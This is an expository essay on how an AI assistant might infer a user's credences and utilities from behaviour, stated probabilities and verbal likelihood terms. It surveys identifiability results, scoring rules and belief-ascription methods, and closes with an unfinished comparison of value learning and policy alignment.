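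Suppose Nadia is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. If $100 is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in rain is 0.5. But if the money is worth twice as much to her on a wet day, when she could spend it on a taxi, the same indifference implies a credence of 1/3. In general, an observer can multiply her credence in each state by any positive number and divide her utilities in that state by the same number without changing her preferences among acts. Without Savage's assumption, her credence in rain could therefore be anything between 0 and 1. The range is narrower in Jeffrey's framework because it also includes her preferences about the weather itself.

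A defender of Savage could count $100 in the rain and $100 in the sun as different outcomes. But then no two tickets would offer the same prize in different weather, so her choice between tickets would no longer measure her credence.

The inference from Sam's detour relied on a similar assumption, that getting soaked by a sprinkler is as bad for him as getting soaked by rain. That assumption is plausible, but it didn't come from watching him.

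### When the wants are known

If an observer knows what an agent wants, the agent's behaviour can reveal a great deal about its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that chooses between two treatments and scores by curing the patient. A hidden factor determines which treatment works. An experimenter varies α, the probability that the factor is present, and watches which treatment the agent chooses. An agent that chooses optimally switches treatments at the value of α where their expected utilities are equal. If it switches at α = 0.25, it must believe that one treatment's advantage when the factor is present is three times the other's advantage when it is absent, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1.

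Economists who study human choices face the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring people's wants from their sequences of decisions. Behaviour alone doesn't identify a person's rewards, beliefs and patience together, but it can identify their beliefs when the reward is known, as it is when a tennis player serves.

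Even if an observer knows what an agent wants, seeing it act in only one environment is not enough to determine its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI agent chooses optimally, that it has learned exactly what its actions lead to in its usual environment, and that the observer can see its decisions and how well they score. In their example, a medical AI has learned that treatment 0 has a good outcome in 40% of patients and treatment 1 in 60%. Doctors then want to use it for patients on a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. One model of the disease that fits the past data implies success rates in the new patients of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1. Another that fits equally well implies 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1. The observer can't tell which model the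 AI has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

The past data rule out some possibilities. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the AI's expected gain from choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without data it could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A user's behaviour in ordinary weeks probably puts similarly loose limits on what she could believe about an extraordinary week.

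The experimenter in the treatment example avoided this problem by changing the environment. An assistant has less freedom to change its user's environment, and it rarely knows her utilities at the start. The favourable results therefore apply best to narrow tasks with an obvious goal, such as landing the spacecraft in Lunar Lander.

### A planner for every reward

So far we have assumed that the person chooses rationally or that the observer knows how she chooses. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops both assumptions. It splits a person's policy, π, into two parts. The *reward function*, R, represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The *planner*, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes any biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function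 are *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π.

An assistant with perfect knowledge of a person's policy already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Even so, for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner (a rule that turns reward functions into policies) that makes them compatible. This is because a planner can output the person's actual policy whatever the reward is.

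Observing behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. It doesn't rule out any beliefs either, because the planner includes the person's false beliefs. Whatever forecast we attribute to Sam, some combination of wants and reasoning errors would lead him to leave the house exactly as he does.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how bad this could be. The *regret* of a plan is how much worse it does than the best available plan, according to what the person really wants. If the worst possible regret is 100, any plan the assistant follows has a regret of at least 50 under some reward function. The assistant can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

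An obvious response is that these planners are contrived and the assistant should prefer simpler explanations. In machine learning, a preference for simplicity does often rescue an inference that would otherwise be hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing. They then construct three splits that are absurd but very simple. Suppose Sam's policy is to take his umbrella when it is cloudy and leave it when it is clear:

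| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs Sam's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Sam does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Sam does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always makes the worst choice |

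These are simple because each row of the table can be described by a program at most a few instructions longer than the shortest program for the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to that shortest program gives a program for Sam's policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any row of the table.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even distinguish Sam's wants from their opposites. Suppose the right split between reward and planner has him wanting to stay dry and being fairly good at it. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, we get a Sam who wants to get wet and is as bad at that as the first Sam is good at staying dry. He behaves the same way, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

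Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that simplicity counts against the right split, because a sensible account of a person has to include more than the policy does. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible split would have to label this effect as a bias, measure it, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this makes the description only 20 bits longer than a row of the table, a standard simplicity prior makes it about a million times less probable.

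That part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by examples but not proven. The proven part assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible split was the shortest program, but only if they already knew that split. Even without the conjecture, the sensible split at best ties with its exact opposite on simplicity.

### Small errors about how the user decides

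*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much ambiguity about a user's rewards would remain if an assistant knew roughly how she makes decisions, and what would happen if the assistant's assumptions were slightly wrong.

If a user follows the softmax rule, in which better actions are more likely but not certain, her policy determines how she would rank every policy in the environment where the assistant observed her. Several reward functions fit her policy, but they all give the same ranking. If she always chooses the best action, her behaviour reveals which policies are best but usually not how she would rank the others.

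The guarantee fails when the environment changes. Suppose Nadia thinks rain is 50% likely, and going out without an umbrella has an expected utility of −1 for her. Utilities of −6 for getting wet and 4 for staying dry average out to −1, but so do −1,001 and 999. As long as the chance of rain is 50%, both pairs predict the same behaviour. If it falls to 49%, the expected utility of going without the umbrella is −0.9 with the first pair and 19 with the second. Taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 0.98, so she would take it if she had the first pair of utilities and leave it if she had the second.

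Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where the distance is small only if acting on one instead of the other would do little harm. Two reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one environment can be at a distance of 1 in another if the probabilities that link actions to results differ at all between the environments, or if the discount on later rewards changes.

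An assistant can run into similar trouble even if the environment doesn't change, when it is wrong about the probabilities its user was acting on. Any such mistake, however small, rules out a guarantee of an error below 0.5. The theorems are about rewards, but they matter for beliefs because the probabilities a person plans with are her beliefs about the results of her actions. If an assistant assumes Nadia knows the true chance of rain when she is slightly off, it has no guarantee of learning what she wants.

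An assistant can misjudge how erratic a softmax user is without harm, because the error only scales the inferred rewards and does not change their ranking. An assistant that assumes perfectly optimal choices does not have this tolerance for error.

These are worst cases, and the one in the example requires a person who assigns a soaking a utility of −1,001, which an assistant could reasonably treat as unlikely. Skalse and Abate also cite an empirical study by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which found that inaccurate models of human behaviour can produce large errors about rewards, but that better models produce smaller errors. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile, even though no proof establishes how good it has to be.

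### More than one set of beliefs

All of this assumes that the user has one true set of credences, hidden from the assistant. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano does not make that assumption. He wants to define a question-answering system that is better informed than any simpler computer program, so he needs a way to specify what a program believes.

Besides asking a program questions and working back from an assumed goal, as with the chess program, Christiano suggests looking at what the program's output depends on. Suppose a program outputs 1 when given the number 113327, which is prime, and would have output 0 if the number had not been prime. Then the program in a sense knows that the number is prime. Christiano isn't sure this can be made precise, since it relies on imagining that a mathematical fact is false.

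An observer can also ascribe beliefs to a program under particular conditions, or to one part of it. A bilingual system that answers differently in English and Spanish could have a separate set of beliefs for each language. If one part of a program arranges data in memory efficiently, an observer could say that this part has beliefs about how the program will use the data.

These methods can disagree about people too. For example, a man might say that flying is safer than driving but drive for nine hours to avoid a flight. His answers suggest that he believes flying is safer, but an observer who assumes he chose to drive in order to arrive alive would conclude that he believes the opposite. He might also feel calm about flying when he is at his desk and terrified when he is at the airport, so an observer could ascribe different beliefs to him in each place.

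Christiano accepts every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs instead of choosing one. His informal test is that the method must not itself supply the knowledge it ascribes to the person. A code that turned a man's footsteps into an accurate weather forecast would fail, because the knowledge of the weather would be in the code.

Armstrong objected in a comment on the post that deducing beliefs from outputs has the same problem as deducing preferences from outputs, which he had shown to be impossible in general, even when simpler explanations are favoured. He argued that someone has to specify the person's irrationality by hand, so the method amounts to "prescribing beliefs" rather than ascribing them. He saw Christiano's dishonest speaker and Spanish speaker as two examples of a much more general problem.

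Christiano didn't answer him directly in the thread, but he did answer another reader, who asked whether a program that converts image files has beliefs about which format is better. He replied that he wasn't assuming there is a fact about what a system believes. People may ascribe any beliefs they like to an addition program, including beliefs about what would please God. This does no harm, because a system needs to do work only to match beliefs that something has made accurate.

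This is a good defence of Christiano's own project, in which the system has to be better informed than every set of beliefs that anyone could reasonably ascribe. But an assistant that acts for a user may have to decide whether to warn the nervous traveller about a delay on the motorway or offer him a cheap flight, and it can't decide that just by knowing that several ascriptions are reasonable. It needs some way to choose among them or weigh them up, and Armstrong's objection applies to that choice.

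### What the ambiguity costs

One reply is that an assistant often doesn't need to resolve this ambiguity. The Jeffrey-Bolker rotation changes none of Nadia's preferences, so an assistant that only wants to do what she would choose can use either set of numbers. Demski builds on this point. Google Maps shows how far inference from behaviour can go when the task stays the same. According to Rawat and Rust, it used 110 million trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. It didn't need to know whether a driver avoided a road because she disliked it or because she wrongly thought it was slow.

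The ambiguity matters once the assistant combines Nadia's utilities with its own forecast. If the assistant puts rain at 20%, her original utilities give an expected utility of 0.4 for taking the umbrella and 2 for leaving it. The rotated utilities, which fit her behaviour equally well, give 0.33 for taking it and −0.71 for leaving it. The assistant would therefore recommend leaving the umbrella if it had learned the original utilities, and taking it if it had learned the rotated ones. The absurd splits of Sam's policy are more dangerous, because an assistant that inferred the opposite of what he wants would try to get him soaked.

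The other reply is that an assistant doesn't have to start from behaviour alone. In Nadia's case, it is enough to assume that she doesn't think her umbrella has anything to do with the weather. In the original numbers, her credence in rain is 0.5 whether she takes the umbrella or not. After the rotation with c = 0.1, it is 0.55 if she takes the umbrella and 0.22 if she leaves it, as though leaving it were a sign of good weather. Within the allowed range, only c = 0 makes the two credences equal, so the assumption brings her credence in rain back to 0.5. The assumption is safe for most users, although their behaviour can't confirm it. Someone who half believes that leaving an umbrella at home brings on rain would fit a negative c instead.

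Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they include views about what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would let an assistant infer the rest. For example, the assumption that people generally dislike being soaked would count heavily against the reversed Sam.

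This seems to me the right response for everyday cases, where the absurd explanations fit the behaviour but nobody would take them seriously.

Behaviour is harder to interpret where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles. An assistant built on one group's assumptions could misjudge users from another, and nothing in their behaviour would correct it. Letting users decide which of their own actions were mistakes doesn't fully solve this, because even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

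## What stated claims and explicit probabilities add

Sam's assistant watched him leave home without an umbrella and couldn't tell whether he thought rain was unlikely or hardly minded getting wet. It could have asked him. A single answer takes the user a few seconds and can distinguish between explanations that would fit a hundred such mornings equally well. But answering is also behavior, so an answer is evidence about the user's beliefs only if the assistant assumes something about how his answers depend on them. This is the *reporting assumption*. It is often easier to defend than the assumptions behind inverse planning, though people have reasons to distort their answers and use words like "likely" in very different ways.

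### One remark from Sam

Suppose Sam says on his way out that there is a 50% chance of rain. The table shows how this changes the probabilities the assistant gave its four hypotheses after watching him leave the umbrella behind.

| Hypothesis about Sam | Before he speaks | If the remark is exact | If he reports imperfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds rain, credence 0.05 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Hardly minds, credence 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
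| Minds rain, credence 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Hardly minds, credence 0.05 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.12 |

If the assistant takes Sam's remark as exact, it can discard both hypotheses that put his credence in rain at 0.05. The probability that he hardly minds rain then rises from 0.68 to 0.97. The assistant has learned about Sam's wants from a remark about the weather, because a man who thinks rain is as likely as not and still leaves his umbrella behind probably doesn't much mind getting wet.

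The last column covers the possibility that Sam speaks loosely and might say "even chance" when he means that he has no idea. Suppose he would make the remark with probability 0.7 if his credence were 0.5, and with probability 0.1 if it were 0.05. The assistant multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the matching figure and rescales as before. The probability that he hardly minds rain rises only to 0.87, and the probability that his credence is 0.5 is 0.77.

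Only the ratio of the two reporting probabilities matters, and here it is 7 to 1. If Sam were equally likely to say "even chance" at either credence, the remark would not be evidence for either one. If he liked to sound gloomier than he felt, and said it more often at 0.05 than at 0.5, the remark would be evidence that he expected a dry day.

Nadia's assistant can learn even more from an answer. Her behaviour fitted a family of credences and utilities, in which her credence in rain was 0.5 − c for some unknown c. A sincere "50%" means that c is 0, which fixes every other credence and utility in the family. If she is rounding, and "50%" means anything from 45% to 55%, then c still lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and the utility of a soaking lies between about −8.6 and −4.6. Throughout that range, an assistant that puts the chance of rain at 20% would advise her to leave the umbrella behind. Its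 advice would change only if her credence were below about 43%.

This works because the Jeffrey-Bolker family contains only rational agents, and because the assistant took her number at face value. If it stops taking her number at face value, the old difficulty returns in a new form, because some reporting rule can reconcile any record of what a person says with any beliefs. For example, if she always says 50%, the rule "say 50% whatever you think" is consistent with any beliefs she might have. Armstrong complained that Christiano's approach prescribes beliefs instead of ascribing them, and an assistant that picks a reporting rule without evidence is open to the same complaint.

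The assistant can get some evidence for a rule from cases where the user's belief is hardly in doubt. It could ask Sam about the chance that a coin lands heads, or about the weather while he is looking out of the window. If his answers are sensible in these cases, his answer about this afternoon's rain is probably sensible too. But he may have a reason to distort his answer about rain that he doesn't have with the coin.

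### Paying for an honest number

Economists have long tried to remove such reasons by paying people for accuracy. They usually use a *scoring rule*, which sets the payment based on the number someone reports and what then happens. Under a quadratic scoring rule, Nadia reports a probability r of rain. If it rains, she receives $100 × (1 − (1 − r)²), and if it stays dry, she receives $100 × (1 − r²). Suppose her credence is 0.5. Reporting 0.5 earns her $75 whether or not it rains. Reporting 0.9 earns her $99 if it rains and $19 if it doesn't, an average of $59. If she wants to earn as much as possible on average, her best report is her actual credence, whatever it is.

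Now suppose that money is worth k times as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she needs taxis. With credence p, she will choose the r that maximises

pk(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − p)(1 − r²)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives pk(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, so her best report is

r = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

With p = 1/2 and k = 2, she should report 2/3. That earns her about $89 on a wet day and $56 on a dry one, which she prefers to a steady $75 because she gets the extra money when she needs it. An assistant that sees the 2/3 can recover her credence only if it knows k. Someone with a credence of 0.8 for whom money is worth half as much in the rain would also report 2/3.

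Smaller payments don't solve this. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that when payments are small, an observer can ignore the fact that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, show that his argument also requires that the person's fortune, apart from the payments for her forecast, doesn't depend on the event. For example, an ice-cream seller might have $100 at the end of a dry day and $50 at the end of a wet one. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what she has, a dollar is worth twice as much to her on the wet day, so k is 2 even for a payment of one cent.

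*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares scoring rules with two other methods of eliciting a person's credence in an event. In one, she prices a note that pays out if the event happens. In the other, she compares a prize she wins if the event happens with a lottery for the same prize. All three methods recover her credence if her utility rises in a straight line with money. If it doesn't, only the lottery comparison is still exact, and only if she has no other stake in the event. With a scoring rule, for instance, a person who dislikes risk will report a number too close to 50%, because that evens out her payments.

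The lottery avoids the trouble with risk because there is only one prize to win or miss, but it still has the trouble with stakes. Suppose Nadia thinks rain has probability p, and she is indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize with probability q on the spin of a wheel. If the prize is worth k times as much to her when it rains, the first option is worth pk and the second q(pk + 1 − p). They are equal when q = pk / (pk + 1 − p), the same formula that applied to the scoring rule.

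Kadane and colleagues get especially extreme results from an example with a market in equilibrium. This is probably because someone who can trade freely in rain tickets will keep buying or selling until one more ticket is worth exactly its market price to her. An observer who then offers her a small bet learns only the market price, not her own forecast.

Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, concludes that probabilities derived from choices need not represent anyone's beliefs, because Savage's assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state is only a tacit convention. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage called the problem serious and said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

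Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may or may not recover within a year. She would enjoy money more if he recovered and they could spend it together. Suppose she is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Her indifference implies a credence of 0.90 in his recovery if money is worth the same to her either way, but about 0.82 if money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers.

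According to Tsakas, earlier solutions each had a drawback. One was to make the payments much larger than any other stake, which requires either enormous or hypothetical payments. Another relied on the person's ability to influence the event, so it can't be used for events that have already happened.

His own method adds a second uncertain fact, the *proxy*, that she has no stake in once she knows whether her husband recovers. Suppose he joins a drug trial without knowing it, and she knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and will otherwise get a placebo. If he recovers, she won't care which one he had. A bet on the drug that counts only if he recovers therefore reveals her credence that he had it, given recovery. A second bet on the drug, which counts only if he stays paralysed, reveals her credence in that case.

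Suppose the two bets put her credence that he got the drug at 0.6 given recovery and 0.3 given paralysis. Her overall credence that he got the drug is 0.5, which must be the average of 0.6 and 0.3 weighted by her credences in recovery and paralysis. Her credence in recovery, with the trial under way, is therefore 2/3. Her credence in recovery given the placebo is 0.4 × 2/3 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.53. Since a placebo changes nothing, this was also her credence in recovery before the trial came up.

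The method fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference, because the two bets then give the same number. It also assumes that the drug has no side effects she would care about. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which lets a researcher replace an awkward assumption with one that is easier to defend.

Few users would have the patience for these bets, and most assistants don't pay for forecasts. But users still have a stake in what an assistant does with their answers. If Nadia wants a taxi and knows that the assistant orders one whenever she puts the chance of rain above 60%, she can say "70%" without penalty, even if she doesn't believe it. Her answer is more trustworthy if she gives it before she knows what depends on it.

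### What people mean by "likely"

People often express probabilities in words, and the same word can mean very different numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret such words in health information. The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% in one study to 21% in another, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. Since these are averages, individual readings must have varied more. Across the pooled studies, the average was about 10% for "rare" and 84% for "very likely". The European Commission's guidelines for medicine labels reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, so a typical reader overestimates the intended risk at least a hundredfold.

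These studies measured what people understand, but an assistant needs to know what its user means, which can differ because speakers have their own motives. Andreadis and colleagues mention an experiment in which polite speakers conveyed lower risks than less polite ones. This suggests that a considerate user might say "it might rain" even when she is sure a downpour will spoil her host's barbecue.

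One remedy would be for the assistant to build a personal dictionary, by asking the user for a few numbers early on and using them to interpret the user's words later. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews have found that each person uses these words fairly consistently, even though people differ from one another. One person may use "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another to mean at least 75%. But other studies find that even one person's meaning for a word shifts with context, including how common the event seems in general, so a dictionary that Nadia's assistant compiled from talk about showers might not carry over to burglaries.

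Giving everyone the same definitions of likelihood terms works poorly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a table of what its terms mean, but *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the numbers readers assigned to the terms matched the official ones badly, and that having the table at hand helped only slightly. Readers interpreted terms for high probabilities as lower than intended and terms for low probabilities as higher, and sometimes even reversed the order of two terms.

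It seems simpler to ask for a number. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) remark in *Verbal probabilities* that people commonly prefer words for communicating uncertainty. But in 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found, most people preferred to receive numbers, with or without words, so perhaps people like receiving numbers more than committing to them.

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that people's intuitive probabilities are overconfident compared with how often they turn out right, and that they break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of separate cases should add up. Overconfidence matters less for inferring what a user believes than for predicting what will happen. If Nadia says "90%" about things that happen 70% of the time, her credences are a poor guide to the world, but she may be reporting them accurately. An assistant that "corrected"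 her answer to 70% would be confusing P_H with the truth.

Inconsistency is worse for the assistant. Nadia might give 30% to the day's first rain falling before noon, 30% to its falling after noon, and 50% to rain at any time that day. The first two answers imply a 60% chance of rain that day. The assistant can't tell from these answers whether her credence is 50% or 60%, or whether she has a single credence at all.

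There is less evidence on how well a stated number predicts a person's choices. The review by Andreadis and colleagues, for example, covered people's interpretations and preferences but not their later decisions. But an assistant can compare its own user's stated numbers with that user's choices. Suppose Sam says there is an even chance of rain, then takes the long detour to avoid the lawn sprinkler. The detour suggests that he minds getting wet, and someone who minds would be unlikely to leave his umbrella at home, as Sam did, if he really thought the chance of rain was even. An assistant that allowed for imperfect reporting therefore lowers the probability that Sam's credence was 0.5 from 0.77 to 0.34. An assistant that took the remark as exact can't revise that credence, so it still gives a probability of 0.62 that he hardly minds getting wet and has to treat the detour as a slip.

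### Scoring "must" and "more likely"

In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present LaBToM, a program that uses a person's actions to score sentences about what that person believes. It assigns a threshold to most words like "must" and "likely". "The player thinks the key must be in box 3" counts as true if the player's credence that the key is there is at least 0.95. The threshold is 0.70 for "likely", 0.30 for "may" and 0.20 for "might". "More likely" needs no threshold because it only compares two credences.

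A language model translates the sentence into a formula built from these terms. An inverse-planning model like the one in the food-truck study then calculates how strongly the player's moves so far support the formula over its negation. A sentence with no evidence either way scores 0.5.

To test it, the researchers made 20 animations of a player in a maze who wants one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be hidden in boxes. The researchers asked 42 people to watch and describe what the player believed. This produced 241 usable sentences about the player's current beliefs and 228 about the player's initial beliefs. Another 94 people rated how likely a selection of the sentences about current beliefs were to be true, and 104 rated a selection of those about initial beliefs.

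In one animation, the player walks away from box 3, opens box 2, finds it empty, and returns to box 3 without trying box 1. Both the raters and LaBToM then give a high score to the claim that the player thinks a red key is more likely to be in box 3 than in box 1. Their scores for the claim that the player *initially* believed box 3 was empty fall only somewhat, since the player may have believed that or may just have thought box 2 was more promising.

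Over all the rated sentences, LaBToM's scores correlated with the average human ratings at r = 0.76. The correlation was only 0.10 for a version that assumed the player already knew where the keys were, and 0.40 for one whose player couldn't plan ahead to fetch a key. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a correlation of 0.92 with 100 participants, but in that study the player knew where every key was and the researchers wrote the sentences themselves. LaBToM's task was harder because it included false beliefs and sentences phrased by other people.

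The experiment supports the general method more strongly than the specific thresholds. The researchers tuned the thresholds to fit the ratings, but even the worst-fitting values they found nearby gave a correlation of 0.71, so the result doesn't show that "likely" means 70% rather than 60%.

The sentences were also claims by onlookers about an animated figure. An assistant would mostly hear users describe their own beliefs, and could work backwards from the thresholds to a user's credence. If Sam says it might rain, a threshold of 0.20 rules out a credence of 0.05, so the assistant learns as much as it would from an exact "even chance". If Sam says "might" about anything above 0.01, the remark is true at both 0.05 and 0.5, and the assistant may learn nothing from it.

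### Beliefs the user never mentions

Users state only a fraction of what they believe, and an assistant may need to know the rest. In *Mind-reading for machines*, Booth and Nittka work out how a program could reconstruct unstated beliefs from a conversation. In their example, a user asks whether Miss Thailand is very beautiful. The machine says yes, and the user replies that in that case he believes she is Miss Universe. The example raises the questions of whether he believed this before he asked and what he will think if the machine tells him that the title went to Miss Puerto Rico.

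One model represents the user by *core beliefs* that he will never give up and a record of everything he has heard, in order. To work out what he currently believes, the program starts with the core beliefs and goes through the record from newest to oldest. It adds each item that is consistent with what it has accepted so far and skips the others. New information therefore overrides old information but never a core belief.

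An *explanation* of the conversation is any starting state that would have led the user to believe everything he asserted and to doubt everything he asked about. Several starting states fit:

- He has a core belief that she is Miss Universe, beautiful or not.
- He believed from the start that she is Miss Universe, but could change his mind.
- He believed that *if* she is very beautiful, she is Miss Universe.
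- He believed the same, and also that if she is very beautiful and doesn't win, the contest is a fix.

Booth and Nittka's program chooses the most cautious of these explanations. It first keeps those with the fewest core beliefs, which eliminates the first. Among the rest, it keeps those that ascribe beliefs to the user as late in the conversation as possible, which eliminates the second. Finally, it keeps those that predict the fewest beliefs in response to any further news, which eliminates the fourth, since that user would object on hearing about Miss Puerto Rico. That leaves the plain conditional, so the program predicts that the news would change the user's mind about the title but not about Miss Thailand's looks. It also predicts that if the machine instead took back its claim that she is beautiful, the user would have no opinion about the title.

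Booth and Nittka report a proof that if a conversation has any explanation, it has one that ranks best when these three tests are applied in order. They also give an algorithm for finding that explanation, though they had not yet implemented the algorithm. This is a better result than simplicity achieved for wants, where the right account of Sam at best tied with its exact opposite. They get it by assuming a lot about the user: that he is sincere, hears nothing relevant from anyone else during the conversation, and revises his beliefs exactly as they describe.

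Under the last assumption, a user who has heard a claim always believes either it or its denial afterwards. The model therefore can't explain someone who hears that the 8:15 train is running, then hears something unrelated, and then wonders whether the train is running after all. It also has no degrees of belief, so it can't represent a user's belief that there is a 60% chance of rain.

The best explanation may also be false. A user who was always convinced that Miss Thailand would win could have produced the same record. The word "then" in the user's reply is a strong hint that the machine's answer changed his mind, but the formal record omits it. The program reaches the same conclusion only because it favors late beliefs. The paper doesn't cover how to translate English into the formal record, and a good deal of the evidence may be lost in that step.

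### Predicting answers to unasked questions

All these methods start with a model of the user, and they go wrong if the model leaves out what the user is really like. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes a check that doesn't depend on having the right model, as part of Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, her proposal for an assistant that learns by questioning its user. The check treats the user's beliefs as a mapping from questions to answers. Questions are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the assistant predicts each answer before it asks, and its correct predictions are counted. If it predicts well, it has learned something about the user's beliefs without needing a prior over them.

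Such a guarantee can be strong. Suppose Nadia's assistant predicts her answers to 300 randomly drawn questions and gets every one right. If its error rate on questions from that distribution were 1% or more, the probability of this would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. This holds however the assistant arrived at its predictions. Sam's posterior, by contrast, depended on a list of four hypotheses and their priors, and calculating it would not reveal that the truth was missing from the list. If an assistant with the same gap takes Kosoy's test, its predictions will fail.

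The guarantee covers average performance on the distribution the questions came from. If the questions were about errands, the guarantee implies little about questions on surgery. A type of question that makes up 1 in 10,000 questions in the distribution would have a 3% chance of appearing among the 300, and the assistant could be wrong about it every time. Kosoy also points out that an assistant can become confident of how a user will answer a question, but in the worst case it can never be certain that no rebuttal would change her answer.

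It also covers only what the user would *say*. If Nadia always claims to be surer than she is, a perfect prediction of her answers reproduces the exaggeration. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies, because a complete record of someone's policy includes all her answers and is still compatible with any beliefs. Kosoy avoids that conclusion by treating the answers as the beliefs. This causes little error when the user answers sincerely and knows her own mind, but it adopts the reporting assumption as a definition.

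Kosoy herself doubts that a stable mapping exists, because people may not have coherent beliefs even over a short time, and asking two ordinary questions in a different order may change the answers. But she thinks that if a user's beliefs are so incoherent that several interpretations are equally plausible, learning any one of them should be good enough. The model would have to be more general, but she doesn't expect learning to become much harder.

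That is reasonable when all the interpretations lead to the same action, but they may not. Suppose Nadia says 60% if the assistant first asks her about the clouds, and 40% if it first asks about last week's sunshine. If the assistant combines her utilities with its own forecast of 20%, its advice changes when her answer crosses 43%. It would therefore tell her to leave the umbrella if it had asked about the clouds first, and to take it if it had asked about the sunshine first.

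## Whether an assistant should plan by the user's beliefs or its own

Nadia's assistant combines her utilities with its own forecast, as value learning requires, so its advice depends on which question it asks first. If it used her credences instead of its forecast, as policy alignment requires, it would tell her to take the umbrella whichever question it asked first, because taking it has the higher expected utility under every combination of credences and utilities that fits her behaviour. But policy alignment seems to ignore the assistant's forecast, which may be much better than hers.

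### One plan with two scores

Suppose Nadia keeps an orchard. One night she is on a long flight, frost is setting in, and her assistant has to decide whether to run the sprinklers over the blossom. Water gives off heat as it freezes, so a steady spray can keep the blossom alive, but if the pump fails before dawn, the blossom will be worse off than if it had stayed dry. Compared with leaving the sprinklers off, success has a utility of +10 for her and failure −10. The pump has failed before, so she thinks the plan has only a 10% chance of success. The assistant has read the pump's service record and estimates the chance at 90%.

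Under value learning, running the sprinklers scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so the assistant turns them on. Under policy alignment, it scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so the assistant leaves them off.

The second calculation assumes that Nadia would stick to 10% whatever the assistant had found out. Demski's rule in *Policy Alignment* doesn't assume this. He writes e for the assistant's epistemic state, which is everything it has observed and worked out. The assistant picks the action a that maximises

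Σ P_H(w given that the assistant takes a when in e) × U_H(w)

where U_H is the user's utility and the sum runs over all worlds w. In ordinary cases, what the assistant does in e matters only in worlds where e comes about. The credence that counts is therefore Nadia's credence in success *given* that the assistant has read the service record and arrived at 90%.

That credence depends on how good she thinks its forecasts are. Suppose she thinks this forecast is L times as likely if the plan would succeed as if it would fail. Her odds on success start at 1 to 9, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by L.

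| L | Her credence in success, given the forecast | Score for running the sprinklers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −8 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −5 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 27 | 0.75 | +5 |
| 81 | 0.90 | +8 |

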